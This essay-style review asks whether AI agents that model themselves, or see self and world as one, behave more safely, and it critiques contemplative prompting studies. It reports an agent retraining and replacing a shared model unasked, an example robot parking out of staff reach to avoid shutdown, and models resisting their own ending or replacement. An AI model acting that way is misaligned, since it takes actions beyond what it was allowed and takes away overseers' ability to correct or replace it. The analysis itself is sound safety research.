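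Irregular, an AI security company, asked the agent to make the application work. The agent retrained the shared model and installed the new version, which would also power future copies of the agent. Nobody had told it to train or replace a model. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to training tools and the model's parameters, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix.

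In Irregular's experiments, retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned, which affected every service and agent using the model. Losing a refusal may not make an agent worse at its task, so this is not clearly self-damage. But Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for self-modifying agents assumes that the agents know which of their actions will modify them. Here, the modification happened through an ordinary software repair.

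### Do models know their own limits?

Shapira and colleagues think their agents lacked the self-model needed to recognise when a task was beyond them and to hand it over to their owner. Researchers have tested parts of this ability in other models.

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could tell when they needed outside tools. Some of the 1,076 tasks required a tool, such as a live weather service, while others, such as translation, could be done without one. In one condition, the models only listed the tools they would need. In another, they carried out the tasks using whatever tools they chose.

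When a task required tools, the five models below all scored above 96 per cent at listing the right ones. They did much worse on the 398 tasks that required none:

| Model | Judged that it needed no tool | Used no tool | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |
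| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% | 96% |

GPT-5 nearly always recognised that it needed no tool, but used one anyway in about four tasks out of ten. Ash's endless background programs showed a similar gap between what an agent can state and what it does. But the three models that used unnecessary tools most often also solved the most tasks, so some of what Li and colleagues count as poor self-awareness may be useful caution.

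*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests whether a model knows what it knows by having it answer a question and then, in a separate turn, state whether it can answer that question correctly. Neither of these tests checks whether an agent knows which processes, files or accounts it runs on, although that knowledge would have saved Ash's email and Claude Code's sessions.

Research on models' wider awareness of their situation gives conflicting results. In some studies reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), models could describe their own training or recognise that they were being tested. In a study by Phuong and colleagues, which the review describes as methodologically strong, the models failed the tasks. The review warns that a model may recognise a public test from having memorised it. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, one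 of the tests reviewed, also rise with scores on a general knowledge test, so a high score may partly reflect general ability.

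## Does modelling self and world as one make an optimiser safer?

An agent that knows what it depends on is less likely to damage itself by accident, but this knowledge doesn't make it care about anything new, and can give it a reason to resist being switched off. Some writers argue that an agent that saw no real division between itself and the world would have a reason to protect all of it, including people, just as a robot that knows it runs on its battery has a reason to keep the battery. Some language models do respond more safely to prompts about the unity of self and world, but those prompts also include instructions to avoid harm and be kind.

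### Bateson's unit of survival

In *Form, Substance, and Difference*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1970) argued that the unit of survival in evolution is "a flexible organism-in-its-environment", not the individual, family line or subspecies that Darwinians had chosen. An organism that considers only its own survival, he reasoned, ends up destroying its environment and therefore itself. For example, deer that strip an island of its plants will starve, however good each is at competing for leaves.

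Bateson applied the same idea to minds. Light from a page reaches the eye, nerves carry a signal to the brain, muscles move, and the movement changes what the eye receives next. Because this loop runs through the body and its surroundings, Bateson concluded that the mind doesn't stop at the skin. That conclusion depends partly on where we choose to draw the boundary, but the claim about survival leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

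Bateson's argument is wrong as a general rule. The deer starve because they don't foresee the effect of their grazing. A selfish animal that did foresee it, and cared enough about next year, would leave some plants to regrow. Similarly, the simulated households that overdrew a shared energy reserve would have preserved it if they had been patient, even if each wanted only its own supply. Bateson's argument is a good reason to model one's environment accurately, but it gives an organism reason to protect only the parts of the environment that it needs and can't replace.

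### Non-duality

*How a Non-Dual Language Could Redefine AI Safety*, a forum post, argues that dividing the world into agent and environment leads an AI to treat everything outside itself as something to exploit. It claims that an AI that saw itself as part of one whole would recognise destroying its environment as self-harm. A commenter objected that the post assumes, without showing, that this division causes dangerous optimisation. The objection is fair, because an agent's model and its objective are separate parts of its design. A robot that is rewarded for avoiding hedgehogs will swerve around them even if its model leaves out its own battery.

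Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, develop the idea in more detail. They propose building AI around four principles from Buddhist traditions:

- mindfulness, or continuous monitoring of one's own reasoning and goals;
- emptiness, or treating every belief and goal as provisional;
- non-duality, or recognising that the boundary between self and other is a construction;
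- boundless care, or concern for the suffering of all beings.

A non-dual AI would still distinguish its own actions from other people's, but it would model itself and its environment as one interdependent process. Laukkonen and colleagues express this with a formula from active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts so as to keep a quantity called free energy low:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln q(s,e)-\ln p(o\mid s,e,\gamma_e)-\ln p(s\mid e)-\ln p(e)\bigr]$$

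Here s is the agent's state, e is the environment's state, and o is what the agent observes. The p terms are the agent's model of how these are related, and q is its current belief about s and e together. The 𝔼 averages over that belief. F is low when the belief fits both the model and the observations. γ_e sets how much the environment's state counts in explaining what the agent observes. The term p(s | e) makes the agent's state depend on the environment's. An agent that believed itself wholly separate from its environment would use p(s) instead.

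The formula doesn't include anyone's welfare. Only a separate formula, for boundless care, adds a variable for the well-being of others. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that emptiness and non-duality "may not alone ensure benevolent motivations", and they warn of "cold wisdom", in which a system understands interdependence without becoming compassionate. They also note that few studies have directly measured whether non-dual insights make people kinder, partly because the insights are hard to produce in a laboratory.

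### Non-duality or kindness?

Laukkonen and colleagues tested their principles on GPT-4o, using 100 harmful requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark. They submitted each request unchanged and with six sets of added instructions. GPT-4o also graded the responses from 0 to 100.

| Added instructions | Do they mention harm or well-being? | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.4 | – |
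| Emptiness | No | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior relaxation (reflecting on one's assumptions first) | Yes | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | Yes | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | Yes | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | Yes | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | Yes | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The combined prompt had a large effect, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) of 0.96. Every gain was statistically significant except the one from the emptiness prompt, which was the only prompt that mentioned neither harm nor well-being.

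Little of this gain can be credited to non-duality itself. The non-duality prompt included the idea that self and other are not fundamentally separate, but it also included instructions to avoid harming others and to consider the well-being of everyone involved. The mindfulness prompt had nothing about the unity of self and world, yet it produced 84 per cent of the gain. The remaining 1.9-point difference is small enough to be due to chance. Laukkonen and colleagues didn't test a prompt with only an instruction to be kind and careful, which might have worked just as well.

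The scoring also favoured kind-sounding responses. Ratings for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of the total. A prompt that raised each of those three ratings by 30 points and changed nothing else would raise the total by 12 points, about as much as the non-duality prompt did. The responses could therefore have become warmer without becoming less harmful.

A better test would use one prompt about the unity of self and world that doesn't mention welfare, and another about welfare that doesn't mention unity. Researchers could try each alone and both together, then score harm separately from tone.

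### The prisoner's dilemma and newer models

A later version of the paper adds a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Shimo's *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, that version reports that the contemplative prompt increased cooperation with a d above 7. A d this large may reflect consistency between runs more than a huge change in behaviour. If a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, a rise of 35 points gives a d of 7.

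Shimo, a software developer, tried a prompt based on the four principles with three smaller models. Each model played 20 rounds against each of six opponents with fixed strategies.

| Model | Cooperation without the prompt | Cooperation with the prompt | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.5% | 99.2% | 1.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 61.7% | 70.0% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 87.5% | 0.32 |

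Shimo suggests that smarter models are less easily swayed by such prompts, but three models with one trial each can't establish a trend. The prompt also had limited scope to increase cooperation, because all three models already cooperated fully with three of the six opponents. It could increase cooperation more in single-round games, where *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect.

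One of Shimo's opponents defected in every round. Without the prompt, Qwen 2.5 cooperated with it once and lost 24 points to 19. With the prompt, the model cooperated 19 times and lost 96 to 1. Its cooperation had no effect on what the opponent did, so a model that understood how its actions were connected to the world had good reason to stop cooperating. Qwen 2.5 seems to have followed the prompt's instruction to be compassionate.

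In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tried a 171-word contemplative prompt on eight mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. With the prompt, the models described the world as safer and more alive, and their responses to harmful requests became safer. This is evidence that the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o. But the prompt combined all four principles, so we can't tell from this result what non-duality contributes. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original paper.

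Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that models responded more safely after long conversations between two copies of a model. Responses were safest when the conversation had drifted into what is known as "spiritual bliss", full of gratitude and abstract spiritual language. This fits the idea that a contemplative outlook matters for safety, although gratitude could have the same effect without any belief that self and world are one.

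Results from one model may not apply to the next. Affonso (2026) found that the company that made a model was the best predictor of how much it cooperated, and that the differences were unstable from one generation of models to the next.

### The farmer and the herd

The argument that an agent will care for a world it depends on has four steps:

1. The agent depends on the world.
2. It knows this.
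3. It therefore protects the parts it depends on.
4. It therefore cares about the rest.

The example of a dairy farmer shows why the last step of the argument fails. The farmer knows that he or she depends on the cows, and feeds, vaccinates and guards them. The farmer also sends them to slaughter when they give less milk, and shoots wolves that come near. The farmer could do all of this while correctly understanding farmer, cows, grass and soil as a single system.

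Suppose that giving each cow more space costs 50 a year, produces extra milk worth 30, and improves the cow's life by an amount we score as 100. If the farmer gives the cow's welfare a weight of k relative to profit, the extra space is worth

$$30-50+100k$$

The farmer provides the space only if k is above 0.2. A better understanding of the farm could change the 30, for example by showing that contented cows give more milk than expected. But it can't determine k, because two farmers could agree on every fact about cows and still disagree about k. The argument therefore needs k as a further premise about values.

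*cooperation without kindness or strategy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way to supply this premise. It distinguishes cooperating out of self-interest from cooperating through "identification", which means counting another person's outcomes as your own. Identification also differs from cooperating with a copy of yourself in the expectation that it will choose as you do. A farmer who identified fully with the cows would have a k of 1, but would have changed what counts as a good outcome as well as how the farm is modelled.

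Defenders of non-duality can reply that the two changes go together. If the boundary between self and other is only a construction, it seems arbitrary to care about suffering on only one side of it. This is a serious argument for people, who already care about their own suffering and might extend that concern to others, but it has much less force for an optimiser. The delivery robot's objective counts only deliveries, so the robot has no concern for its own welfare to extend. Its objective would stay the same even if it stopped distinguishing itself from the town around it.

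An AI that saw people as part of itself might not protect them either, because concern for a whole can justify sacrificing a part. The non-dual forum post's author replied to critics that an AI would treat the world like a body and wouldn't let one arm grow out of proportion. But people cut their hair and let surgeons remove a diseased appendix.

An AI's dependence on people offers them some protection. An AI that needed people to run power stations and make chips would have a reason to keep them alive and working, whatever its objective. That reason would disappear once machines could do the same work.

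### A reason to avoid the off switch

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point per step for 100 steps, and staff plan to switch it off after step 40 and leave it off. The robot can give up 2 points to park where they can't reach it.

| Choice | Score if its model leaves out the robot | Score if its model includes the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within reach | 100 | 40 |
| Park out of reach | 98 | 98 |
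| The robot's choice | Stay | Park out of reach |

Including the robot in its own model stops it from selling its battery, but it also gives the robot a reason to avoid the staff. Being switched off means 60 fewer points, so the robot has this reason even without a fear of death. A commenter on the non-dual post made the same objection, arguing that an AI told to mine gold would realise that it first had to make sure nobody turned it off, and that seeing itself as part of the world would make this easier to notice.

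Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls such steps "unintended instrumental actions". They help an agent pursue its objective, but its designers never asked for them. Hibbard argues that an agent will take such steps to protect itself if its model includes its own vulnerability. In one of the book's examples, a chess machine smashes a rival machine that might beat it.

Leaving the robot out of its own model would be a poor safeguard. The robot would still sell its battery, and it might learn from experience that its points stop when someone presses the switch. Hibbard instead proposes agents that model themselves, and considers learning human values accurately the key to avoiding unintended instrumental actions. An agent that valued what the staff wanted could understand what the switch does and still let them use it.

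Designers could also reward the robot for being switched off, but the amount would have to be very precise. In this example, a reward below 58 points would leave it with a reason to hide, and a reward above 60 would give it a reason to get itself switched off. If the staff planned to come after step 10 instead, the right reward would be between 88 and 90 points.

A better reply from defenders of non-duality is that an agent with a wider sense of self should mind less about losing any one part. Hao and Ho (2026) provide some evidence for this in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained copies of five open-weight models, each to use "I" for one of five things: the model's weights (its parameters), the running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. The training examples only defined what "I" meant and contained no wish to protect it.

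The models then had to approve or reject plans to end one of these things permanently. Compared with the original models, they were more likely to reject plans to end whatever they identified with, by 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights and 27 for the model family. They usually became more willing to let the other things end, so changing a model's idea of itself mostly changed which plans it resisted.

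Hao and Ho also asked the models to approve a plan to shut them down and give their work to a replacement.

| What the model identified with | Approved replacement by an identical copy | Approved replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, without this training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |

A sense of self that extends beyond one running process made the models more willing to be shut down, provided that an identical copy would carry on. But approval fell when a different model would replace them, and developers need that kind of replacement to correct a dangerous model. When the models could shape a successor, they also tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

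These were choices in written scenarios, and none of the models learned to identify with humanity or the whole world. A model that did might readily accept its own shutdown, but it might also resist anyone it considered a threat to the world, including developers trying to correct its idea of what the world needs.
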